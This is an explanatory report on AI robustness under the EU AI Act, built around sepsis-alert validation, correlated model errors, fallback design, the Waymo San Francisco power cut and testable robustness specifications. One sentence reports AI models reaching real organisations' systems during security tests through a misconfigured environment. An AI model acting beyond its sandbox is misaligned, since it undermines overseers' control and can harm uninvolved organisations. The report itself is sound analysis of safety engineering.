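Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which each hospital can fine-tune on its own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared both versions on 227,091 hospital visits in four American health systems. The new version did better at every site, with an AUC of 0.82 to 0.92, against 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. One weakness of the first version was that it used antibiotics as an input, so it could be credited with detecting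 sepsis that a doctor already suspected.

The differences between hospitals remained large. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, Michigan needed an alert threshold of 14, while Emory Healthcare in Georgia needed 37. Michigan would have caught less than 60% if it had used Emory's threshold. All four health systems had fine-tuned the model first, so the study can't show how it performs without local data. The alerts may also have prompted some of the tests and antibiotic orders that the study counted as evidence of sepsis, which would make the model look more accurate than it is. However, the recorded rate of sepsis did not change when the new version was introduced.

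By Epic's own count in August 2025, 731 hospitals in 95 organisations used the second version, and more than 100 organisations still used the first.

### Other tests under natural shift

Epic's first model may be a worse case than most. *External validation of AI-based scoring systems in the ICU* (2025), a meta-analysis of models for intensive care, found that performance tended to fall on outside data, but by less than earlier studies had suggested. It also cautions that the AUC doesn't measure whether a warning comes in time to be useful. In a 2019 competition to predict sepsis, the AUC fell only mildly at a new hospital, but on a measure that rewarded timely warnings, the predictions there scored worse than making none.

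Even the AUC sometimes falls sharply. *Prediction of antimicrobial resistance from MALDI-TOF mass spectra using machine learning* (2025) tested models that use a kind of chemical fingerprint of bacteria to predict whether they will resist an antibiotic. When the training and test data came from different datasets, the AUC fell by between 0.065 and 0.225, depending on the bacterium, the drug and the type of model. A drop of 0.225 would lower a respectable AUC of 0.85 to 0.625, about the same as that of Epic's first model in Michigan.

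In another case, models for diagnosing appendicitis in children did worse at a second hospital. *External validation of predictive models for diagnosis, management and severity* (2025) attributes this partly to a different frequency of appendicitis, but also lists the after-effects of the pandemic and differences in referrals and record-keeping. Retraining the models showed promise in restoring performance. Such studies usually measure the total drop well but can seldom determine how much each cause contributed.

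A model can also become out of date at the site where it was developed. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* (2022) trained a sepsis model on intensive-care patients from 2008 to 2010 and applied it to patients from 2017 to 2019. For every 100 patients, it missed one more of the 11 with sepsis and raised seven more false alarms among the 89 without. Ward staff would struggle to notice such a slow decline over almost a decade.

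Language models have a similar problem when users' prompts differ from those in the training data. In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, Seegmiller and Preum (2026) trained 81 models on 4.68 million real prompts and tested them in 192 settings where the prompts came from a later period, another group of users or another region. The test prompts were ordinary requests that nobody had corrupted or made deliberately difficult. The models still followed instructions less well after such shifts, particularly when the users came from other groups and regions.

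An average can hide this sort of failure. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (2026), which examines 28 deployments in education, healthcare and software engineering, uses the term "distributional concealment" for cases where a good overall score hides poor performance for a minority, for beginners or in an unfamiliar setting. In the invented age table above, for example, the overall sensitivity of 90% hides the 84% for older patients.

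### What people do with the system

Article 15(4) singles out interaction with people as a source of errors. The simplest errors come from inputs the designers didn't expect. For example, a nurse might type the patient's temperature, 38, into the heart-rate field as well. A heart rate of 38 is unusual but possible, so a range check may accept it. For the patient in the simplified model above, whose real heart rate is 110, the mistake lowers the risk score from 0.43 to 0.08, and no alert appears.

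People also change how they respond to correct outputs. Alarm fatigue, for example, is the tendency to ignore alarms after too many false ones. The invented alert fires about 64 times a day across the hospital group, and about 52 of those alerts are false. If busy staff dismiss a random third of all alerts without looking, they act on only 3,000 of the 4,500 correct ones. This lowers the hospital's sensitivity to 60%, although the model's is still 90%.

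When Epic's first model raised an alert in Michigan, the patient had a 12% chance of having sepsis, so staff had to examine eight patients to find one case. For the second version, Wong and colleagues calculated that hospitals would have to handle 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that began within the next 12 hours. Hospitals can reduce the number of alerts considerably by silencing repeats for the same patient for eight hours, but the remaining alerts are no more accurate, and most are still false.

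The opposite mistake is over-reliance, in which people trust an output, or the absence of one, more than they should. Suppose that before the sepsis alert was introduced, doctors spotted 70% of cases early by themselves. If they keep looking just as hard, and their misses are unrelated to the model's, doctors and model both miss only 10% × 30% = 3% of cases, or 150 patients a year. If doctors start to assume that no alert means no sepsis, the number rises to 500. The figure of 150 is optimistic, since patients who are hard for the model to identify are probably hard for doctors too.

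For this reason, testing the model alone can't show how useful the alert is. A better measure is how many patients it finds that the staff would have missed. In the 2021 Michigan study, Wong and colleagues found that Epic's model identified only 183 sepsis patients who had not received timely antibiotics, 7% of all patients with sepsis.

Over-reliance may also get worse with time, if people lose skills they no longer practise. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* reports skill atrophy among the harms in its deployment cases, though documented cases can't show how common it is. Alarm fatigue doesn't protect against over-reliance, because a nurse can dismiss most alerts as noise and still feel reassured when a patient has none.

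### Other systems and chains of agents

The hospital's other systems can make the alert less reliable even when they are working as intended. A busy laboratory may send a result two hours late. The bedside monitor may record a heart rate of 130 while the nurse's chart has 85, entered just before the patient got worse. The alert's designers have to decide in advance which value to use. Using the newest reading can mean choosing a loose sensor's error over a nurse's careful measurement, while using the most worrying one adds false alarms to a ward that already has too many. Waiting for someone to check which is right delays the alert, and a patient with sepsis may need treatment sooner.

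Late data already limits Epic's second version. Its scores are unreliable in the first hour of a visit unless the results of a complete blood count have arrived. Wong and colleagues note that hospitals differ in how quickly they can draw and process the blood. The same software therefore gives reliable first-hour scores for more patients in a hospital with a fast laboratory.

Errors can travel further when one AI agent's output becomes another's input. Suppose one agent summarises a patient's notes, another fills in a referral from the summary, and a third books the treatment. If the summary turns "no longer takes blood thinners" into "takes blood thinners", the later agents receive a clear sentence and none of the original wording that might make them doubt it. If each of ten steps is right 98% of the time, and no step corrects an earlier one, the whole chain is right about 82% of the time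 (0.98^10 ≈ 0.82).

That calculation is crude, because agents sometimes recover. In the bit-flip experiments by Rubey and colleagues, some agents finished the task after sending a tool a malformed command. The chance of recovery should depend on how the tool fails. If a tool times out or returns an error message, the agent has a reason to try again or ask for help. If it returns yesterday's lactate result in the right format, the agent would need a second source, or some knowledge of what the value ought to be, to suspect anything. An experimenter who only makes tools crash will therefore overestimate how well an agent copes with bad data.

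Agents can also act on a false assumption about the environment they are in. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that some of its models had reached real organisations' systems during security tests, because the test environment was misconfigured and not closed off as intended.

### The declared operating range

A developer cannot test a system under every condition it could face, because there are too many combinations. Even twenty yes-or-no conditions, such as whether the patient is over 75, has cancer or has just had surgery, make 1,048,576 combinations. That is ten times the invented hospital group's yearly admissions, and most combinations would never occur in the test data.

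A longer list of test conditions would not help with conditions that nobody has thought of. In 2018, nobody could have listed COVID-19 as a test condition for Epic's model. The problem is even harder for a chatbot, because its users can type anything. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) points out that writing down a probability distribution over all possible inputs gives no reason to believe future users will follow it. Testing particular scenarios supports a narrower claim about those scenarios.

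Some official definitions of robustness don't specify which conditions a system must withstand. Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Vagueness*, cite a technical report on neural networks, adopted at European level, that describes robustness as maintaining performance under any circumstances. No system could meet that description. They propose asking instead which aspect of performance has to stay stable and against which disturbances, and the answers depend on the use. A model that reads CT scans may have to work across different scanners, patient sizes and radiation doses, which don't matter to a sepsis alert.

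A provider can put its answers into a declared operating range, which states the conditions in which it has tested the system and vouches for its performance. For the sepsis alert, the range might cover adults on general wards whose lactate result is less than six hours old. A stated range makes the provider's claim possible to check, although how to set and test the limits is a separate problem. The software can also withhold scores for patients outside the range, and the hospital can see which patients need watching in some other way.

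Epic's advice about the first hour sets a partial operating range. It keeps staff from acting on scores that Epic had found to be erratic, but it also leaves many patients without a usable score. At Emory, 10% of sepsis cases met the criteria within the first hour and before a blood count was available, and at Michigan 30% did. Wong and colleagues excluded these patients and then set the threshold to catch 60% of the rest. The model therefore caught about 54% of all sepsis cases at Emory and 42% at Michigan. Some of the excluded patients were perhaps so ill on arrival that nobody needed an alert. But a hospital that sees only the 60% figure will overestimate how many sepsis cases the system catches.

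A range can also give false confidence about the patients inside it. Each of a patient's readings may be within its tested limits even though the tests never included that combination. Software can also enforce limits only on things it measures. When the hospital stops giving preventive antibiotics, every surgical patient stays within the declared limits for age, ward and lactate, so the alert keeps issuing scores, which are now too low. The provider could add the antibiotic policy to the declared range, but only after someone realises that it matters.

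## Redundancy, fallback and safe shutdown

When a patient falls outside the sepsis alert's declared range, or the alert breaks down, the hospital needs another way to detect sepsis. The simplest backup that Article 15(4) allows is a copy. In a non-binding guide to robustness, Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA (2025), recommends automatic copies of models, data and logs, with tools for restoring them. Copies help after a server failure or a deleted file, but finding the patients that the sepsis model misses requires a second system that works differently.

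### Two systems checking the same patient

Suppose nurses also work out a rule-based score, which adds up points for abnormal readings. The alert misses 10% of sepsis cases and the score misses 20% (both figures are invented). If the misses are independent, both systems miss 10% × 20% = 2% of cases, or 100 of the hospital group's 5,000 sepsis patients a year. The general formula is

share missed by both = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

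where p₁ and p₂ are the two miss rates and ρ is the correlation between the misses. Independent misses have a correlation of zero, and the correlation rises as the systems tend to miss the same patients. With ρ = 0.4, the result is

0.1 × 0.2 + 0.4 × √(0.1 × 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.8) = 0.02 + 0.048 = 6.8%

The score now finds only 160 of the 500 patients that the alert misses, instead of 400, so both systems miss the other 340. A correlation of 0.4 is more than half of the maximum possible with these miss rates, which is 0.67 and would mean that the score misses every patient that the alert misses.

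A small group of difficult patients is enough to produce this correlation:

| Invented figures | Sepsis cases | Alert misses | Score misses | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical signs | 4,500 | 90 | 600 | 12 |
| Few signs | 500 | 410 | 400 | 328 |
| Total | 5,000 | 500 | 1,000 | 340 |

The misses are independent within each group but correlated overall, because both systems are more likely to miss sepsis in the 500 patients who show few signs of it.

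The hospital also has to decide what to do when the two systems disagree. If staff respond whenever either one fires, they miss only the 340 sepsis patients that both systems miss, but they get more false alarms. Assuming an invented specificity of 85% for the score and independent false alarms, the number of false alarms rises from 19,000 to 30,400 a year. If staff wait for both to fire, false alarms drop to 2,850 a year, but the hospital misses 1,160 sepsis patients. A third system would allow a majority vote, but the vote is still wrong when two of the three make the same mistake.

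### Evidence that errors coincide

John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the independence assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986). Working separately, students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from the same specification. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. After acceptance tests, Knight and Leveson ran every program on a million random inputs.

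The programs were very reliable individually. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times as many as their individual failure rates would predict if the failures were independent. Some programmers had made equivalent mistakes in the hard parts of the problem. The experiment shows that separate teams don't guarantee independent errors, but it covered a single task, so it can't give a correlation to use elsewhere.

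Language models share errors too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions on one public leaderboard, and of 71 models to 14,042 questions on another. When both models in a pair got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time on average on the first leaderboard and 60% on the second. Random choices among the wrong options would have matched 13% and 33% of the time.

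Random choice is a low baseline for agreement, because a tempting wrong option attracts anyone who doesn't know the answer. Still, if one model checks another by comparing answers, a shared wrong answer goes unnoticed whatever its cause. At the second leaderboard's 60% agreement rate, the comparison would reveal a problem in only 40% of the cases where both models are wrong. Kim and colleagues measured how often wrong answers match, not how often two models are wrong together, so the 60% is not a value for ρ.

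On the first leaderboard, sharing a developer raised agreement on wrong answers by about 7 percentage points, and sharing a base architecture raised it by about 8. More accurate models also agreed more on their errors, even when their developers and architectures differed. A hospital that bought the two most accurate models on the market might therefore get less redundancy than it expected.

Kim and colleagues also simulated 20 firms that each used a randomly chosen model to rank job applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3% if the firms had ranked applicants at random. Some of the rejected applicants were presumably unsuited to the job, so the gap is not all due to error.

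### What diversity can add

Different training data, methods and sensors each remove a different shared cause of error. A second sepsis model trained at other hospitals may detect sepsis in types of patient who are rare at this one. But if it reads the same laboratory feed, the change of units causes errors in it too. A rule-based score doesn't learn from mislabelled records, but the change of units also affects it if it includes lactate. A score that uses only breathing rate, blood pressure and alertness doesn't depend on the laboratory, but it leaves out a useful measurement.

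None of this helps much with a patient who shows no measurable sign yet. To estimate how often both systems still miss the same case, the hospital must run them on the same patients and find the missed cases some other way, such as by reviewing patient records later.

### Handing over to a fallback

Running two systems on every patient takes staff time, so a hospital may prefer to keep the simpler one in reserve. A monitor then watches the main system and its inputs, and hands over to the fallback when something looks wrong. With invented limits, the sepsis alert's handover could work like this:

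1. The provider sets the limits before release. Software checks the age of each patient's lactate result and compares the day's median lactate with that of the past 90 days.
2. If one patient's result is more than six hours old, the software withholds that patient's score and asks a nurse to work out the manual score.
3. If the day's median falls by more than half, the software withholds all scores and shows every ward that the alert is off. Nurses start scoring all patients by hand.
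4. An engineer finds and corrects the cause. The alert then runs for 24 hours without showing its scores to the wards, while the engineer compares them with the nurses' scores.
5. A named doctor switches the alert back on, and the software rescores everyone still in hospital.

The conditions for switching the alert back on are stricter than those for switching it off. If they were the same, a median close to the limit could turn the alert on and off repeatedly, and staff would lose track of whether it was working. An earlier version of the model could also serve as the fallback, but it would use the same bad lactate values.

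The monitor can miss a fault, which leaves a faulty alert in use, or trigger falsely, which replaces a working alert with the weaker manual score. The following figures are invented. Suppose the data are faulty on 10 days out of 1,000, and the monitor catches nine of them but also triggers on 2% of the good days, about 20 in all. The hospital group has about 14 sepsis patients a day. The manual score misses 20% of them and the working alert 10%, so each false trigger adds about 1.4 misses, or 27 in total. If faulty data make the alert miss 60%, each correct trigger avoids about 5.5 misses, or 49 in total, so the monitor is worth having. If it triggered on 5% of good days, false triggers would add 68 misses, and the hospital would be better off without it.

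A fallback also has to be better than the faulty system it replaces. In the first section's example, the unit mix-up raised the alert's miss rate to 20%, the same as the manual score's. Switching to the manual score would gain nothing, and the hospital would do better to run both until someone fixed the units. *A New Perspective On AI Safety Through Control Theory Methodologies* (Ullrich, Zimmer and colleagues, 2025) says that replacing an AI system with a traditional one at a safety threshold works for many kinds of AI, but limits what the AI can do.

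A false trigger can be dangerous if it makes the system shut down. In October 2021, a test car from the self-driving company Pony.ai hit a road divider and a traffic sign in California. According to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), federal investigators explained that a diagnostic function could mistake a harmless rounding difference for a mismatch in the car's location. The automated driving system switched itself off, and the car crashed within 2.5 seconds.

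### Stopping or continuing with less

A fail-safe plan works only if the system has a safe state and can reach it in time. A lift can usually stop where it is, but an aircraft in flight can't, so its essential systems must keep working after a fault, perhaps with reduced function.

Switching off the sepsis alert is safe if nurses take over at once. On a night shift with few staff, running a reduced version that ignores lactate and uses only vital signs might be better. The provider would have to test that version separately and tell the wards how many more cases it misses.

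AESIA proposes that a system first alert the people responsible, then shut down automatically if nobody responds within a time established as safe. This suits software whose work can wait, but is less suitable for a car in the middle of an intersection, where stopping can create a new hazard.

### Waymo in the San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, told its state regulator that it had 829 driverless cars in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m. (Waymo, 2026).

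Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, and they crossed more than 7,000 dark intersections that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). Sometimes a car sends a remote worker a request to confirm that it can proceed, and waits for an answer. Waymo had introduced these checks early in its deployment, out of caution. At about 5 p.m. the number of requests rose well above normal, answers slowed, and some cars stood still at dark intersections. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m.

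The fleet recorded 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in the area. In over 96% of them, the car drove on by itself, and people had to retrieve the rest, up to 64 cars. Waymo points out that some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion.

Standing still was probably safer for the passengers than entering a confusing intersection, but the stopped cars obstructed others. The San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency (2026), writing also on behalf of the city's emergency services, reported that a disabled Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Another blocked a fire unit on its way to a burning building, and a public transport vehicle was delayed by 41 minutes. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on these calls, mostly on hold.

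The city and Waymo disagree about how often stalled cars obstructed first responders. Waymo's representative conceded a "small number of instances" at a regulatory conference in January, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). In later written answers, Waymo mentioned two cars that first responders moved by hand, while the city documented at least four such incidents. The San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency acknowledges that its records are incomplete and that the cars' effects are hard to separate from those of the power cut.

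A "minimal risk condition" is the stable state that an automated vehicle should reach when it can't continue. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith wants the industry's classification standard to set a minimum for what counts as one. He says a car that pauses in an active lane where a human driver wouldn't has arguably not reached this condition, and that its system should then be classified as one that still needs a human to take over, which is a lower level of automation than Waymo claims.

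Leaving the lane isn't always safer than stopping in it, though. In October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi stopped, then started to pull over and dragged her 20 feet. A safe-stop rule therefore has to account for what is around the car, which a fault may leave the car unable to detect.

Waymo's fallback also failed because the power cut made many cars ask for remote help at once. Suppose each of 800 cars needs help 1% of the time, independently of the others (invented figures). About eight cars then need help at any moment, and hardly ever more than 20, so enough staff to help 20 cars would almost always suffice. A power cut can push requests far above that number because the cars no longer need help independently. Smith adds that poor management of the queue can lengthen delays further, that stalled robotaxis blocked one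 another, and that a loss of wireless communication would have cut off remote help entirely.

The hospital's fallback has the same weakness. If a manual score takes five minutes, a nurse can easily work one out for one patient whose lactate result is late. When the alert is switched off for a ward of 30, scoring everyone by hand every four hours takes 150 minutes of nursing time per round.

Waymo says it now gets an alert when requests about dark traffic signals suddenly increase, and can mark a whole region as blacked out. Waymo's Chinmay Jain told a city hearing that cars in such a region no longer need to contact remote assistance at dark signals (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). This eases the queue for remote assistance but also removes a human check. Whether it makes intersections safer overall depends on how often remote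 workers used to stop a car from making a mistake.

*Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (Cyprus Mail, 2026) reports two proposals for regulating robotaxis. Philip Koopman, an autonomous vehicle expert at Carnegie Mellon University, wants regulators to require proof that robotaxi operators can handle an earthquake. Missy Cummings of George Mason University calls for rules that require backup remote operations.

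California's new rules of April 2026 don't go that far. They require companies to answer first responders' calls within 30 seconds and let local emergency officials issue electronic orders that keep vehicles out of an area, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. Manufacturers must also describe how their vehicles reach a minimal risk condition and report each "vehicle immobilization". The California State Assembly explains that this term covers only stops in an active lane that end with someone retrieving the car or a human driving it. Most of the 1,593 stops in December wouldn't count under that definition, including any in which a car blocked an intersection for ten minutes and then drove on. The public utilities regulator's separate two-minute measure includes them.

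The California Public Utilities Commission approved Waymo's expansion to more of California in August 2026, after asking how the company would protect riders during major disruptions. A San Diego transit operator had objected, citing the power cut. But the commission's staff left the question of safe driving on public roads to the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), according to the *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026). By then, Waymo cars had been involved in more gridlock in San Francisco, on the Fourth of July, and the city's mayor was asking for statewide standards for emergencies and major events, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026).

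### Functional-safety documents

Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on a system doing its job correctly, such as a brake controller applying the brakes. The main international standard, IEC 61508, predates modern machine learning, which standards bodies have begun to address.

*ISO/IEC TR 5469* (2024) is a technical report, so it gives advice but sets no requirements. It distinguishes between using AI to perform a safety function and using a conventional safety function to control an AI system's hazards. It discusses redundancy with diverse components, monitors that switch to another system, and supervisors that keep an AI system's outputs within safe limits. Using the nurses' score as a fallback for the sepsis alert follows the same idea.

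The *ISO/IEC TS 22440* series is intended to build on that report. Its three parts cover requirements, guidance and examples of use, and ISO and IEC were still drafting them in 2025. A technical specification can contain requirements, but companies have to follow them only if a contract or law says so, or if they claim to comply.

For road vehicles, *ISO/PAS 8800* (2024) already requires manufacturers who follow it to derive safety requirements for the AI components, analyse how those components could fail, test them, and argue from evidence that the remaining risk is acceptable. They must also plan monitoring after release. The document is a publicly available specification, a provisional type of standard that ISO reviews after three years. It covers systems installed in the vehicle, so a shortage of remote workers like the one in San Francisco is largely outside its scope.

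None of these documents gives a provider the AI Act's presumption of conformity. AESIA expects a different text, the European draft prEN 18229-2, to become the main standard for assessing accuracy and robustness.

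## Writing a robustness specification that can be tested

Article 15(4) leaves out the details needed to turn "as resilient as possible" into a requirement that a system can pass or fail, so the provider has to supply them. The provider must state which aspect of performance has to stay stable and which disturbances it has to withstand, which Tamponi and colleagues call "robustness of what" and "robustness to what". The provider must also state the conditions of use, the largest permitted loss of performance, the test, and the response when the loss exceeds the limit.

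### Choosing the measure and the limit

Nolte and colleagues point out that a model may look more robust under one accuracy metric than under another, so the choice of metric can decide whether it passes a test. In the first section's invented example, the unit mix-up lowered the sepsis alert's sensitivity from 90% to 80%. If the number of false alerts stays the same, overall accuracy falls only from 80.5% to 80.0%. The alert would therefore meet a specification that lets accuracy fall by two points, even though it misses twice as many patients with sepsis.

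Tamponi and colleagues want the choice of measure to depend on how harmful each kind of error is. A video filter for children should rarely let harmful material through, even if it blocks some harmless videos, whereas a shop may accept false alarms to catch most shoplifters. For the sepsis alert, sensitivity matters most, but the specification also has to limit false alerts. Otherwise the provider could make the alert fire for every patient with a missing laboratory value and report no loss of sensitivity.

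Stability alone isn't enough either. An alert that never fires has a sensitivity of 0% with or without a disturbance, so it loses nothing. The specification therefore needs a minimum level as well as a permitted loss:

S₀ − S ≤ δ and S ≥ S_min

Here S₀ is the sensitivity without the disturbance, S is the sensitivity with it, δ is the permitted loss and S_min is the minimum.

The permitted loss should depend on how long the disturbance is likely to last. For the invented hospital group, a loss of five percentage points means 250 more missed patients if it lasts all year, but only about seven if it lasts ten days. The specification should also quantify the strength of the disturbance, since "missing laboratory values" could mean one value for one patient or every value for a week.

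### A specification for the sepsis alert

The following specification and all its thresholds are invented. It applies to adults on general wards, and the alert threshold stays the same in every test. An alert counts as correct only if it arrives before staff start treating the patient for sepsis. If later alerts also counted, delays in laboratory results might seem harmless. In the tests that measure sensitivity and specificity, sensitivity must also stay at or above 85% and specificity at or above 75%.

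| Disturbance and strength | Pass mark | Test | If the alert fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| White blood cell count missing for every patient | Sensitivity and specificity each fall by at most 5 points | Run 1,000 past sepsis cases and 4,000 other admissions with and without the value | Withhold scores from patients without a count |
| All laboratory results 2 hours late | Sensitivity falls by at most 3 points | Replay the same records with later arrival times | Nurses score patients by hand during such delays |
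| Lactate result more than 6 hours old | Software withholds the score and asks a nurse for a manual one within 5 minutes, every time | Insert 500 old results into a test copy | No release until the provider fixes it |
| Lactate in the wrong unit | Software withholds all scores and informs the wards within 4 hours | Send a test copy one day of results in the wrong unit | No release until the provider fixes it |
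| New hospital | Sensitivity at least 85%, specificity at least 75% | Run with alerts hidden until reviewers have confirmed 400 sepsis cases | Alerts stay hidden; the provider adjusts the system and tests it on new patients |

A pass mark also needs a rule for chance. Suppose that, without the white blood cell count, the alert misses 40 of the 1,000 sepsis cases that it found before, but finds 10 that it missed before. The net loss is 30 cases, or 3 points. With b cases lost, c gained and n tested, the standard error is

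√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n = √(50 − 0.9) / 1,000 ≈ 0.7 points

The upper end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval is 3 + 1.645 × 0.7, or about 4.2 points, so the alert passes. If the provider had tested only 200 cases, with 8 lost and 2 gained, the observed loss would still be 3 points but the upper end would be 5.6. The alert would then pass a rule based on the observed loss but fail one based on the upper end, so the specification has to state which figure the rule uses.

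Under the same rule, the alert has to find 351 of 400 cases, or nearly 88%, to show a sensitivity of at least 85% at the new hospital. A hospital with 20,000 admissions a year would need about five months to collect 400 cases at the usual sepsis rate of 5%. Reviewers would also have to look for sepsis among patients who got no alert, since the test would otherwise count no missed cases. Even if the software correctly withholds the score for all 500 old lactate results, the true failure rate could still be as high as 0.6%.

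Writing down a time limit can expose a weak design before anyone runs the test. The handover in the previous section withholds all scores when the day's median lactate falls by more than half. If "the day" means the past 24 hours, it takes roughly half a day for enough results in the wrong unit to accumulate and pull the median down that far. The monitor would miss the four-hour limit, and the provider would need a faster check, such as checking the unit itself.

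The specification still has gaps. It tests each disturbance separately, although a laboratory may deliver results that are both late and incomplete. It also sets one minimum for all patients. In the earlier age table, the alert's sensitivity was 84% for patients aged 75 and over, so the alert would fail a minimum of 85% for each age group even without a disturbance. Nolte and colleagues read the AI Act as requiring providers to measure accuracy separately for each group they intend the system to be used on, and to assess each component as well as the whole system.

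### Statistical, formal and field tests

The ISO/IEC 24029 series covers robustness tests for neural networks. According to Tamponi and colleagues, its first part distinguishes statistical, formal and empirical methods, its second part describes formal methods, and a planned third part should cover distribution shift and deliberate attacks. The series doesn't cover the simplified sepsis model from this report's second section, which isn't a neural network, but the same methods work for it.

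Statistical methods compare performance on disturbed data with performance on an undisturbed reference set, as in the test with the missing white blood cell counts. The result holds, within a margin of error, for patients like those in the records and for the disturbance as the tester simulated it. A simulation can be misleading if it changes the correct answer. *Companies developing compliance with requirements* (2025), a guide from the Spanish supervisor AESIA, describes a test of a system that detects false reports. The tester randomly replaces 5% of the words in each report, or ten words in a 200-word report, and studies how much the output changes. If one of the new words replaces "not", the correct classification may change, and a stable answer would then be a mistake.

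Formal methods prove a statement about every input within stated limits. The simplified sepsis model gave a score of 0.43 to a patient with a lactate of 36, a temperature of 38.0 and a heart rate of 110. Suppose these measurements can be wrong by up to 4, 0.3 and 5 respectively. In this model a higher value of any input raises the score, so the lowest possible score comes from the lowest value of all three:

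z = −0.3 − 0.05 × 4 − 1.0 × 0.3 − 0.03 × 5 = −0.95

The score is then 0.28, still above the alert threshold of 0.20, so the alert fires for this patient under every combination of errors within the limits, including ones that no tester would have tried.

AESIA calls a guarantee of this kind local because it covers only inputs close to one tested example. A global guarantee covers all valid inputs. In the simplified model, errors within the limits cannot lower z by more than 0.65, so every patient whose correct measurements give a score of at least 0.33 still gets an alert. But no provider can guarantee that small errors never change an alert, because a tiny error can move a patient's score from just above the threshold to below it. AESIA wants providers of high-risk systems to verify both local and global robustness. It acknowledges that global limits are harder to define when individual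 inputs, such as the pixels of an image, have no meaning of their own.

A formal proof doesn't show whether the patient has sepsis, and it doesn't cover the unit mix-up, which lowers this patient's lactate by 32 instead of 4. The calculation was easy only because the model is simple. In a neural network, a higher heart rate might raise the score for some patients and lower it for others, so checking the extreme values isn't enough. Tamponi and colleagues note that formal methods rely on restrictive assumptions.

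Empirical methods rely on experiments, observation and expert judgement. The hidden run at the new hospital is an empirical field test, and it exposes the system to odd combinations of readings and local recording habits that nobody thought to simulate. However, staff can't respond to alerts they don't see, so the run can't reveal alarm fatigue or over-reliance. A five-month run that starts in April would also miss winter infections.

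### How strict the limits must be

A specification can be clear and still too lenient. Nolte and colleagues reconcile the "appropriate" level of robustness in Article 15(1) with "as resilient as possible" in Article 15(4) by treating "appropriate" as a general principle that Article 15(4) makes specific. On their reading, the appropriate level is the highest possible one.

Articles 8 and 9 of the AI Act also limit what is "possible". Article 8 takes into account the system's purpose and the generally acknowledged state of the art. Article 9 lets the provider balance measures for different requirements against each other and accept some remaining risk. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) asks CEN and CENELEC to write the Act's standards. It defines the state of the art as accepted good practice, which doesn't necessarily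 include the latest experimental research.

"As resilient as possible" is so heavily qualified that it comes close to "appropriate", but the two standards can still require different things. Suppose the alert loses 3 points of sensitivity when the white blood cell count is missing, and an established way of estimating the missing value would reduce the loss to 1 point. A provider that needs only an appropriate level of resilience could accept the 3-point loss, which is within the permitted 5. If the provider must reach the highest possible level, it would have to adopt the method or show that the method does too much harm elsewhere, for example by causing extra false alerts. A specification can make this checkable by requiring the provider to record which improvements it tried and why it rejected them.

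Nolte and colleagues also find the wording on robustness stricter than that on cybersecurity, where systems need only be "resilient". They suggest this may be because unintended disturbances, unlike attacks, are mostly within the provider's control. This argument is good for software bugs but weaker for a pandemic or a laboratory that changes its units without notice.

Article 15(1) also requires consistent performance, and Nolte and colleagues suggest that low variance over time could serve as a measure of consistency. Some variance is unavoidable. The hospital group has about 417 sepsis patients a month, so even if nothing changes, the alert's monthly sensitivity will usually fall between 87% and 93%. A rule that treated every month below 90% as a breach would wrongly flag a stable system about half the time.

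### What the European standard should contain

The Commission's standardisation request requires the robustness standards to cover everything in Article 15(4), but it sets no robustness thresholds. Like all the other standards requested, they must include objectively verifiable criteria and workable methods for assessing compliance where applicable. The request is more detailed on accuracy, where providers must select, declare and reliably measure metrics and levels.

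In 2024, the Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) explained why the robustness standard would probably leave many choices to providers. According to its *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, it may be impossible to list every technique or to prescribe how to measure robustness for every system, so the standard should instead set criteria for choosing robustness measures and the conditions under which providers test, monitor and report robustness. The JRC also warns that a document containing only guidance can't support a presumption of conformity, and that many abstract requirements would be counterproductive. Such a standard would require the sepsis alert's provider to fill in a table like the one above, but the provider would still have to choose the 85% figure.

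AESIA's guide describes how to fill in the specification. The provider sets robustness goals and metrics, plans and runs experiments, analyses and interprets the results, and decides whether the system is robust enough. If it isn't, the provider can add safeguards, change the goals or rethink the experiments, and then repeat the process until the system meets the goals.

Repeating the process is reasonable during development but risky as a final test. A system whose true loss is exactly at the limit has a 5% chance of passing the confidence rule above. After ten attempts, each with new data, it has a 40% chance of having passed at least once. The provider should therefore fix the limits before the final test and keep that test's data separate. In one of AESIA's examples, the provider stores every experiment with the model version it tested, which would let an assessor count the attempts.

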